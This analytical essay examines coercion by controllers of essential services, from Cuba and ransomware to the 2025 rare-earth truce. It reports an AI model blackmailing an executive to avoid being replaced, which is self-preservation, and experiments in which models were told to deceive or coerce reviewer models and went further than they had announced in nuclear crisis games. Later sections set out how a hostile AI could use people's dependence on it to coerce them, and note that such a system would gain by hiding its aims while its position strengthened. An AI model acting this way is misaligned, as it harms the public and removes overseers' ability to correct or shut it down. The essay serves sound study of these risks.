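- The coercer has tied several demands to one punishment, so meeting one of them brings no relief.
- Someone else can impose the punishment and wants more than the coercer does.
- The target's concession reveals something that leads the coercer to ask for more.

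All three problems could arise when a company threatens to withhold a service. A software company might threaten a hospital over both an unpaid bill and a contract. The company's own suppliers might be able to stop the service even after the company had settled with the hospital. A hospital that paid quickly would reveal that it had money. Pauly's remedies are to attach a separate punishment to each demand, control others who could punish the target, and show the target how much the coercer already knows.

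His evidence comes from four disputes over nuclear weapons programmes. South African leaders in the 1970s and 1980s expected that signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would bring no relief from sanctions, because they thought the sanctions were also aimed at apartheid. Saddam Hussein stopped making concessions in the 1990s after concluding that nothing he did would get sanctions lifted. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

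This evidence is stronger than most in the field because much of it comes from the targets' own archives and recordings. It therefore meets George's demand for information about how both sides made their decisions. But it covers only four disputes over one kind of weapon, which is a narrow base for general conclusions. The Iranian case also suggests that a coercer's record of broken assurances need not prevent a deal. Iran made its bargain four years after American and British air power helped overthrow Qaddafi, even though both governments had assured him in 2003 that they would not seek regime change. The United States reimposed the sanctions on Iran in 2018, so Iran's trust proved misplaced.

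*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, applies its argument to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, offered significant concessions. Roosevelt replied on 3 September with two more conditions. Nomura conceded more the next day, and the Americans refused again. Pauly concludes that Japan's leaders came to believe the embargo would continue whatever they did. That may be right, but the American demands were so large that Japan might have rejected them even with a perfect guarantee that complying would end the embargo.

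Pauly also thinks that a coercer can promise more convincingly not to use force than to lift sanctions. It can usually keep the first promise by doing nothing, while sanctions continue until somebody acts to end them. A threatened cutoff differs in the same way from one that has begun. A supplier that has kept the service running only has to leave it alone, but one that has stopped it must restore it, and the target can't be sure that it will until the service is back. Starting the punishment first, which Schelling thought was often necessary, may therefore make the threat easier to believe but make it harder to believe the promise to end the punishment.

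Automatic threats carry a similar danger. In May 1940 the German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city and ordered preparations for a raid. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives on it. An automatic cutoff is a more credible threat, but the target then has to trust both the coercer and the arrangements for stopping the cutoff.

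### Promises about a service the target still needs

After the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, it still had to trust American promises, but it didn't depend on the United States for electricity. A city that yields to its electricity company still depends on that company afterward. The company can repeat the threat at no extra expense, so it needs some way to convince the city that it won't.

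| Measure | Why the target might believe the promise | What happens to the coercer's leverage |
|---|---|---|
| A record of restraint | Breaking the promise would hurt the coercer in later disputes | It remains |
| An outside guarantor | A court, regulator or other government can penalise a breach | It falls, and may disappear if the guarantor can run the service |
| Staged exchange | Neither side gives up much before the other does | It shrinks with each stage |
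| Handing over control | The target can run the service itself | It disappears |

The strongest guarantees therefore require the coercer to give up the most. Handing over control of the service makes sense only for a coercer with a single, one-time demand, such as a payment or a prisoner's release. A coercer that wants lasting obedience must keep that control, so it cannot offer this guarantee.

A guarantor also has to be independent. In 2023 the United States agreed to release 6 billion dollars of Iran's frozen oil revenue in return for five American detainees, and sent the money to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. The detainees came home in September. Hamas attacked Israel before Iran had used any of the money, and Washington persuaded Qatar, which was a friend of the United States as well as a go-between, to freeze the money again.

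In a staged exchange, the coercer gives up its leverage only as fast as it gets what it wants. Suppose it splits the demand worth 40 into four steps worth 10 and hands over control of a quarter of the service after each one. If the coercer cheats after the first step, the target has lost 10 instead of 40. After three steps, the coercer can threaten only the remaining quarter, worth 25 to the target. With a 0.8 chance of a cutoff, the target expects to lose 20 by refusing the last step and 10 by taking it, so it still has reason to comply. The method works only if both the service and the demand can be divided. A city could take over its power stations one by one, but a quarter of a payment network may be useless.

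Some promises need no guarantee because complying makes the coercer less likely to carry out the threat. Pauly's example is President Erdoğan's threat in 2016 to send Syrian refugees from Turkey into Europe. The European Union gave Turkey billions of euros to look after the refugees, which made Turkey less likely to send them on. Similarly, if a power company demands money to repair a failing plant and the city pays, the company has less reason to cut off power.

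A target can also protect itself after yielding by looking for substitutes while the service is running. If it can find them in 20 days and the next demand comes after a month, it can refuse. The risk of further demands therefore matters less when the target can find substitutes quickly. To prevent this, a coercer may demand that the target sign a long contract or give up its backup system. Such a demand should make the target doubt the coercer's other promises, because a coercer that intended to make no more demands would have little need for it.

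### What happens when ransomware victims pay

Criminals use ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files, to demand money for unlocking them. Victims have usually lost the service already and must decide whether to trust a stranger to restore it.

In May 2017 the WannaCry attackers hit 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded ransoms of 300 to 600 dollars. A week later only about three hundred victims had paid. Pauly attributes this to a lack of assurance, since victims doubted they would get their files back and the attackers made little effort to restore them. But many of the computers may have held nothing worth 300 dollars, or their owners may have had copies elsewhere, so distrust probably explains only part of why so few paid.

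The mayor of Baltimore refused to pay a $76,000 ransom in 2019, partly because the city had no guarantee of getting its files back and partly because he objected to rewarding criminals. The city later put the cost of the attack at about $18 million, but it would have had to rebuild many of its systems even if it had paid. If payment could have avoided the whole cost, a one in 200 chance of success would have justified it.

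Nobody knows what share of victims pay, because many never report an attack. Coveware, a firm that negotiates for victims, says 85 percent of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. A 2025 survey by the insurer Hiscox found that 80 percent of the affected businesses had paid. The two samples must differ greatly, and both firms sell services to possible victims.

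Official figures show how much victims paid in ransom, but not what share of victims paid. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports from banks, counted $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. The number of incidents fell only slightly, from 1,512 to 1,476. Police action against two of the largest criminal groups probably contributed to the drop in payments.

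Research suggests that having a substitute for what is being withheld is a major reason targets refuse demands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs and colleagues (2023) studied 481 attacks known to the Dutch police or a Dutch security firm. Victims who could restore their files from backups were about 27 times less likely to pay.

Paying often fails to restore a business's data or prevent further demands. In the Hiscox survey, 60 percent of the businesses that paid recovered some or all of their data, and 31 percent received another demand. These figures are self-reported, but individual cases show both problems. In 2024 the parent company of Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, paid 22 million dollars after an attack. It still took weeks to restore its main services, and a second criminal group then claimed to have the stolen data and demanded more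 money. The second demand illustrates the problem Pauly describes, in which another party can punish the target after it has settled.

That year British police also searched the computers of LockBit, a large ransomware group, and found data from victims who had paid. Victims can't check whether stolen data has been deleted, but a city can see at once whether its electricity is back. A supplier that wants to keep its other customers also has more reason than an anonymous criminal to restore what it stopped. A known supplier's promise to restore service immediately may therefore be easier to trust than a ransomware group's promise to delete data. It is harder to trust the supplier not to cut off the service again the following year, because it still controls it.

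### How the Cuban missile crisis ended

Under the public terms of the settlement, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for a vague American guarantee not to invade the island. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of 27 October 1962. Robert Kennedy also privately agreed that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union kept the arrangement secret. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes this more cautiously as a "hedged promise" to withdraw them at some future time.

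The secrecy mainly protected Kennedy. If the trade had been public, Americans and their allies might have thought he had given up an ally's missiles under pressure. Khrushchev wrote to him privately to seek written confirmation of the deal, saying he understood "the delicacy involved for you". Robert Kennedy returned the letter, so Khrushchev had to rely on a promise that he could neither publish nor prove. The United States kept the promise by withdrawing the missiles from Turkey about six months later. Kennedy's officials refused to acknowledge the trade for twenty-five years.

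Khrushchev needed to save face too, and the public guarantee let him say that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and had now achieved that by other means. Kennedy had made this possible by demanding the removal of the missiles but not of Fidel Castro. George and Simons add that some of Kennedy's advisers knew of an old Bolshevik doctrine that favoured retreat in the face of overwhelming danger, so they thought a Soviet leader could accept one. The retreat still damaged him politically, and his handling of Cuba was among his colleagues' complaints when they removed him from power two years later.

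Historians disagree about whether the trade involving the missiles in Turkey was decisive. Pauly cites Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found evidence in Soviet archives that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's terms without the trade. Pauly concludes that the guarantee against invasion mattered more. The archival evidence weakens the case for the trade, but it can't show how much the guarantee mattered compared with the fear of war, which was intense by then. The guarantee was also partly an inducement. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in 1961, before the Soviet missiles arrived, so promising not to invade gave the Soviet side something it had lacked before the crisis.

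### Why a private threat may work better

Many political scientists have argued that leaders should threaten in public, because the risk of looking weak if they back down makes the threat more believable. Shuhei Kurizaki pointed out in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that the target's public also hears such a threat, which makes yielding more humiliating. If the threat is private, the target's leaders can give in without being punished for it at home. In his model, a private threat can be as effective as a public one even though it is less believable.

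In the worked example, suppose that making the threat in private lowers p from 0.8 to 0.76, because the coercer could drop it without embarrassment, and lowers F from 15 to 5. The target now loses 76 by refusing and 75 by yielding, so the private threat succeeds where the public one failed, even though it is weaker.

Kurizaki illustrates the argument with a dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he would use troops to enforce the American claim if a tribunal failed to settle it. The tribunal's one British member then sided largely with the Americans, so Britain could present the outcome as a legal judgment. Canadians were still furious, which suggests that keeping a threat private protects leaders from humiliation better than it protects people who can see what they have lost.

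Haun also recommends giving weak leaders face-saving options. With essential services, the best time to offer them is before the cutoff. If a supplier threatens a mayor in private, the mayor can concede and announce a routine change to the contract. After the power goes out, residents will want to know why, and any concession will look like surrender.

Privacy has a disadvantage for the target, as Khrushchev found. If nobody else knows about the bargain, the coercer can break it without damaging its reputation. A court or regulator bound to confidentiality could reduce this risk by witnessing the promise, provided it could lawfully approve the demand.

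### The rare-earth truce of 2025

China and the United States combined threats, face-saving and weak assurances in their 2025 trade dispute. In April, after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets.

On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths, which would have applied to some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November. He met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to a truce.

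| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended for a year | The rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms; port fees on Chinese ships | The October export controls; port fees on American ships |
| Reduced or dropped | A tariff over the drug fentanyl, from 20 to 10 percent; the threatened 100 percent tariff | Retaliatory tariffs on American farm goods |
| Kept | Many other tariffs and export restrictions | The April licensing rules |

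Pairing the suspensions let each government retreat without admitting it and tell its public that the other had made concessions. The White House presented the agreement as a great victory, stressed Chinese promises to buy soybeans, and said that new general licences would in effect remove China's earlier controls. China's commerce ministry listed the matching suspensions as the joint result of negotiations between equals, and did not say that China was giving up its export licensing system.

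The assurances were much weaker. Both governments suspended their measures until 10 November 2026 instead of repealing them, so each could still threaten the other again. The United States was already trying to reduce its dependence. In July 2025 its Defense Department had agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. The truce gave the United States another year to find substitutes, and extra time like this helps any target that yields before it is ready to refuse.

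The dispute supports the view that face-saving can help end a confrontation even without lasting trust between the two sides. But each side could also do the other serious economic harm, so the dispute doesn't show that face-saving caused the settlement. It's also unclear who coerced whom. China's controls probably helped get the American ownership rule suspended, and Trump's tariff threat may have helped get the controls suspended. A hospital threatened by its software supplier would have little to suspend in return, so it couldn't present its surrender as an exchange.

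### Would yielding to a machine be more humiliating?

No government is known to have yielded to a demand that an AI system made for its own purposes, so any answer is speculation. Yielding might be less humiliating than giving in to a rival state, because no foreign leader would celebrate and voters might see the system as a hazard that officials had to manage. Schelling's reasoning about Guantánamo implies that giving way to an earthquake is less embarrassing than giving way to Castro.

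However, an AI system that makes demands resembles Castro more than the earthquake. People might find it especially degrading to take orders from something they had built as a tool. Voters would also ask why officials had let a machine gain so much control, and those officials might refuse to yield mainly to avoid that question. Blame for incompetence could matter more, and national pride less, than in a dispute between states.

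Officials might find it much easier to yield without humiliation if they could describe the concession as something routine. If the system wanted more computing power for a hospital network, they could call it an upgrade and few people would object, but they could not disguise giving the system the power to appoint ministers.

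## Which controllers of automated services could meet the conditions

How humiliating it is to yield depends partly on who makes the demand, and the same is true of the other conditions for successful coercion. Control of a service gives a coercer something to withhold, but it doesn't supply a clear demand, a believable promise or stronger motivation than the target's. Four kinds of coercer might control services that run largely on software:

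- a state that can give orders to companies on which other countries depend
- a company that runs a service itself
- a small group of people who command automated systems
- one or more AI systems pursuing aims of their own

### The four coercers compared

The table uses the five areas in which the lists of George and Simons, Jakobsen, and Jentleson and Whytock overlap. It assumes that the coercer already controls the service and wants a limited concession, such as the repeal of a law, rather than lasting control, which targets have strong reasons to refuse anyone. The verdicts are judgements about typical cases, so there will be exceptions.

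| Condition | State | Company | Small group | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coercer cares more than the target | Doubtful: the demand often concerns how the target governs itself | Unlikely: shareholders can sell up and leave the dispute, but a government can't | Likely met: members who have broken the law together face prison if they back down | Doubtful: the risks a model accepts can depend on how someone describes the situation |
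| Clear demands and terms | Likely met: professional diplomats can settle the details | Likely met: its contracts already define the service and how each side can end it | Doubtful: if the members fall out, two leaders may make different demands | Doubtful: models in tests have often done something other than what they announced |
| Urgency | Likely met: emergency powers let it act before a court hears a challenge | Doubtful: contracts often require notice, and a court may order it to keep the service running | Likely met: it has to finish before the police find it | Likely met: it could act on many services faster than officials could meet |
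| Fear of escalation | Likely met: it can add tariffs, sanctions or military force | Unlikely: after a complete cutoff it has nothing worse to threaten | Doubtful: it may seem reckless, but a few arrests could end the threat | Doubtful: officials could badly overestimate or underestimate what it can do |
| Terms the target can safely accept | Doubtful: an election can replace the leaders who made the promise | Likely met: a court can seize its property if it breaks its word | Unlikely: members need an amnesty before they dare give up control | Unlikely: it can't sign a binding contract, and a newer version might not keep its promises |

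No coercer in the table is likely to meet all five conditions. The state comes closest, mostly because it has means of pressure besides the cutoff. A different demand could change some verdicts. For example, if a law would put a company out of business, the company may care more about repealing it than anyone in government cares about keeping it.

### States that act through suppliers

A state can withhold a service it doesn't own. A Just Security article predicts that governments will press AI companies based in their territory to serve foreign policy. It notes that Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but that American cloud companies, which must obey American law, still operate key facilities. A Canadian ministry could therefore lose a service over a dispute in which its supplier has no stake.

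Acting through a supplier also reduces the government's own losses from carrying out the threat. In an earlier example, a cutoff would lose the coercer 60 and gain it only 30 on average, which made the threat hard to believe. If the supplier bore 50 of that loss, the government would lose only 10, for an average net gain of 20. The supplier would have good reason to lobby against the cutoff, but the government could still make it obey, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026.

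Targets can respond by acquiring leverage of their own. According to Just Security, only a handful of countries could plausibly build everything they need for AI, and even they may not be able to become completely self-sufficient. Just Security recommends that countries become the best in the world at some part of the supply chain, such as a specialised step in chipmaking, so that others depend on them too much to cut them off.

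It also recommends agreements that guarantee access. In February 2025, France and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework for a one-gigawatt data centre in France that would serve the Emirates. The Emirates gain computing power from a trusted partner but come to depend on French electricity and law. Such agreements spread the risk of a cutoff among several countries without removing it. A poor country with nothing scarce to offer in return would have to rely on its partners' goodwill.

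### Starlink, the Pentagon and suppliers' leverage

Just Security treats Elon Musk's power over satellite internet coverage in Ukraine as a preview of the leverage private companies will gain from dependence on AI. In 2023 Musk said he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, a Russian-held port in Crimea, because agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. The refusal limited what Ukraine's forces could do, which is closer to denial in Pape's sense. It was not coercion, because Musk did not ask Ukraine to change any policy. Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had no comparable replacement.

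The United States reacted very differently when a supplier tried to limit what its military could do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence contracts.

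The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

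Asking for limits on how a customer uses a product is different from threatening to withdraw it. The appeals court accepted an argument about what Anthropic *could* do to its models, so a supplier may be penalized for having leverage before it uses any. Each side could also accuse the other of coercion. The government could say a private company was trying to dictate military policy, and the company could say the government was punishing it for its opinions.

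The two governments probably differed largely because of their alternatives. Ukraine could not do without Starlink in the middle of a war, while the Pentagon could buy AI models from other American companies. A company that openly threatens a government that has other suppliers should therefore expect a harsh response. A hospital or a small city has no comparable way to punish a supplier, and could only look for a new one or ask its government for help.

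### Small groups that need fewer helpers

In the past, people who wanted to deny a country an essential service usually needed many others to cooperate. The Ulster strikers of 1974 relied on workers in power stations and fuel depots, who could have gone back to work if they had lost sympathy with the strike.

Governments have a similar weakness. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the leaders. AI could remove much of this check by doing the security forces' work.

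Kulveit and colleagues write about states, but their reasoning also applies to a small group that controls a service. If a dozen people could keep the service off without help from its workers, they would not have to persuade those workers that their cause was just. They could also keep their plans secret more easily than a trade union could.

The group would be weaker than the strikers in other ways. Many Protestants supported the strike, which made it politically difficult for the British government to suppress. A government could treat a dozen people with no following as ordinary criminals.

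They would also find it hard to restore the service. A strike ends when the workers return to their jobs, but members of a group that had put lives at risk could face prosecution as soon as they gave up control. They would need an amnesty from the government they had coerced, which might later withdraw it. If the government understood this, it would doubt that meeting the demand would bring the service back.

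### How dependence could help a hostile AI

An AI system that wanted power might not have to seize it if people already depended on the system. The argument for this view combines an account of how societies lose the ability to manage without AI with a separate claim about how a hostile system could exploit that dependence.

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of the dependence, without assuming that any AI is hostile. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Labour's share of American output, for instance, has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. If AI replaces people in these roles, people lose the influence they had because they were needed.

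Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can act more independently of them. Taxing AI companies and giving the money to the public would protect people's incomes, but would similarly leave citizens depending on the state much more than the state depended on them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that reliance on AI could be hard to reverse. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that do, and AI-managed operations soon move so fast that only more AI can keep up. Eventually, they say, nobody could remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people would have lost the skills to take over. They compare this to power grids, which a country can't shut off without immense harm.

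*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of personal views, applies this to a hostile AI. It argues that people tend to willingly give important work to the most capable system they can get, so the first system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy.

The essay accepts that people could physically switch such a system off, but doubts that they would agree to. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay also imagines a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Removing the AI would only restore a standard of care that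 was recently acceptable, but people would see it as killing 100 patients a week.

*Can't we just unplug it?* adds that every widely used system benefits somebody who therefore has a reason to resist its removal, so it is unclear who the "we" in the question would be. The essay predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems may cause about as much resistance as economic dependence.

Dependence could change the outcome of a threat even if the threat stayed the same. In an earlier example, a target never yielded because it would lose 85 by yielding but only 70 by taking the service back by force. Suppose that after years of automation few of its staff can run the service, and it would now lose 110 by using force. If the target is certain that the coercer will carry out a cutoff, it now yields, because it expects to lose 85 by yielding, 100 by holding out and 110 by using force.

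### Why dependence may not be enough

AI systems also depend on people. Mohseni writes that this dependence would end if AI could do all the work humans do and robots could take over the rest of the supply chain. Until then, a hostile system that cut off essential services could lose the workers it relies on.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before robots could run mines and chip factories, people would still be needed, however much they used AI.

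A hostile AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it could survive a long conflict, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could win a short one. A hospital would suffer from a cutoff within hours, while a data centre might run for months before a shortage of new chips mattered. This dependence fully protects people only if they can hold out until shortages affect the AI.

Another reply is that many AI systems, or many copies of one system, might not act as a single party. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that AI systems may fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them. A system that ran a power grid and another that ran hospitals might seek different concessions, and each might prefer that the other bear the consequences of a cutoff. A government could then try to make a separate deal with one of them. But this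 disunity could also lead to conflict between the AI systems, and people might suffer badly in it.

People can also keep alternatives to an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system, but has no workable replacement. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills and tested plans for switching over would make stopping the system less disruptive.

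Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary. The more benefit people give up by limiting AI, the more they gain by evading the limits, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. Companies and workers also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace, so those skills may disappear before AI replaces them. But these pressures should be weaker for emergency plans, because keeping a few hundred people able to run a power grid by hand costs far less than limiting AI throughout an economy.

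The argument from dependence also fits quiet accumulation of power better than open coercion. MIRI's essay attributes much of the difficulty of a shutdown to disagreement about whether any danger exists. A system's threat to cut off a city's electricity would settle much of that disagreement, and people who had objected to an expensive shutdown might accept one. A patient hostile system would therefore have reason to make no demands while its position was still improving.

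### Why people and AI might fail to agree

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a bargaining model of war to AI systems with broadly human abilities. In such models, fighting harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement both should prefer. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one can't trust the other to keep the bargain. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI.

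Disagreement about who would win a fight can prevent a settlement. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both put the AI's chance of winning at 50 percent, the AI would accept anything above 40, and people would give up as much as 60. If the AI puts its chance at 80 percent while people still put it at 50, the AI will insist on at least 70, which is more than people would give up, so no settlement can satisfy both.

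Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such disagreements. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret what happens inside AI systems, and humans and AI systems analyse information differently. An AI system could demonstrate its abilities, for instance by briefly interrupting a service, but doing so would also warn people to prepare.

Trust can fail even when both sides agree on their current chances of winning. Suppose that 100 units are at stake, that people would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins, and that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 80 percent within a year. People can expect 40 from fighting now but only 10 from fighting in a year, so the AI could then push them down to 10. It might sincerely promise to leave them 40, but they would have no way to hold it to the promise.

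These problems affect threats to withhold services as well as wars. Officials who misjudged an AI system might treat a real threat as a bluff or yield to an empty one. Pauly's assurance dilemma would also be severe, because each improvement in the system's abilities would make its threats easier to believe and its promises harder to believe. But states also face uncertainty and shifts in power, and they settle most of their disputes without war. Goldstein's argument is a reason to expect more failures between humans and AI than between states, though it doesn't show how many more.

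### Experiments with threats and blackmail

For some time, the best-known evidence of coercion by AI models came from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

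Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested newer models on each other. In three of their five settings, one model asked another to approve something it had grounds to reject, such as insecure code. The researchers told the first model to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they also gave it tools that could penalize the reviewing model or raise the risk of harm to a named person in the scenario. For each combination of models and scenario, they planned 100 runs with each instruction and another 100 with no instruction.

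The table gives the rise in approvals across these three settings, in percentage points.

| Instruction to the first model | All runs | Runs in which the model tried and followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 19 | 18 |
| Deceive | 31 | 36 |
| Coerce | 6 | 15 |

Coercion did worst by both measures. Its figure for all runs is low partly because some models refused to coerce, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95 percent of its runs. Smith and colleagues think the figure of 15 is probably too high, because the runs in which a model tried may differ from the rest in other ways. All six figures also include the effect of extra attempts, since a model with an instruction could keep trying after a rejection.

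Models differed greatly in how often they made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in nearly every run. Across all the settings that tested coercion, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in under 1 percent of its 2,221 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in four of 2,240. These rates are far lower than in the 2025 blackmail test, but the two can't be compared to measure progress because the models in the new study had orders to coerce, while Claude Opus 4 was trying to avoid being replaced.

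Threats seem to have had little effect on the reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made one, and it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98 percent of its runs. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80 percent of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. No reviewer that approved a request gave the threat as a reason.

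Smith and colleagues suggest that the first model's other arguments may have either convinced the reviewer or given it a face-saving excuse to yield, and they cite George and Simons for the second possibility. Models that threatened constantly got approval about as often as models that hardly threatened at all, which makes it more likely that the other arguments were decisive.

The results were different when two models had to agree on a meeting time. Without an instruction to use pressure, the first model got its preferred time in 3 percent of runs. With an instruction to coerce, it did so in 54 percent, but another 45 percent ended with no meeting. This task more closely resembles a service-denial threat because both sides lose if they can't agree.

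The study gave the models a means of pressure, so it tests how they use leverage, not whether they can acquire it. The researchers don't consider this setup realistic for high-stakes work, where a well-designed system would not let a model punish its own reviewer. The targets were AI models with a document to check. A mayor responsible for a city's hospitals has much more to lose and might respond to a threat very differently.

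### Models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

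Threats rarely worked. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that includes alerts and warnings as well as attacks. Opponents de-escalated in response only 25 percent of the time, and only 18 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that they may regard any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The set-up may also have contributed. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that the country would lose its allies if it backed down, so a model that played its part well would not surrender easily.

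The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but when it chose more serious actions, it usually went further than it had said it would. If such a coercer threatened to cut off half a city's power, the target could not safely assume that it would cut off only half.

In the games, copies of the same model did not become allies when Payne cast them as rival leaders. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Copies with a shared goal might still cooperate well.

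Payne's study had no human players for comparison, but it cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. All three companies have released newer models since Payne's games, and the differences among the three models he tested suggest that results for one may not hold for its successors.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its most extreme actions rose from 175 to 900. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. George and Simons count urgency among the conditions that favour the coercer, but in these games a cautious player escalated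 much further when it faced a deadline. A coercer that set a short deadline for a government with AI advisers might provoke an attack instead of the concession it expected.
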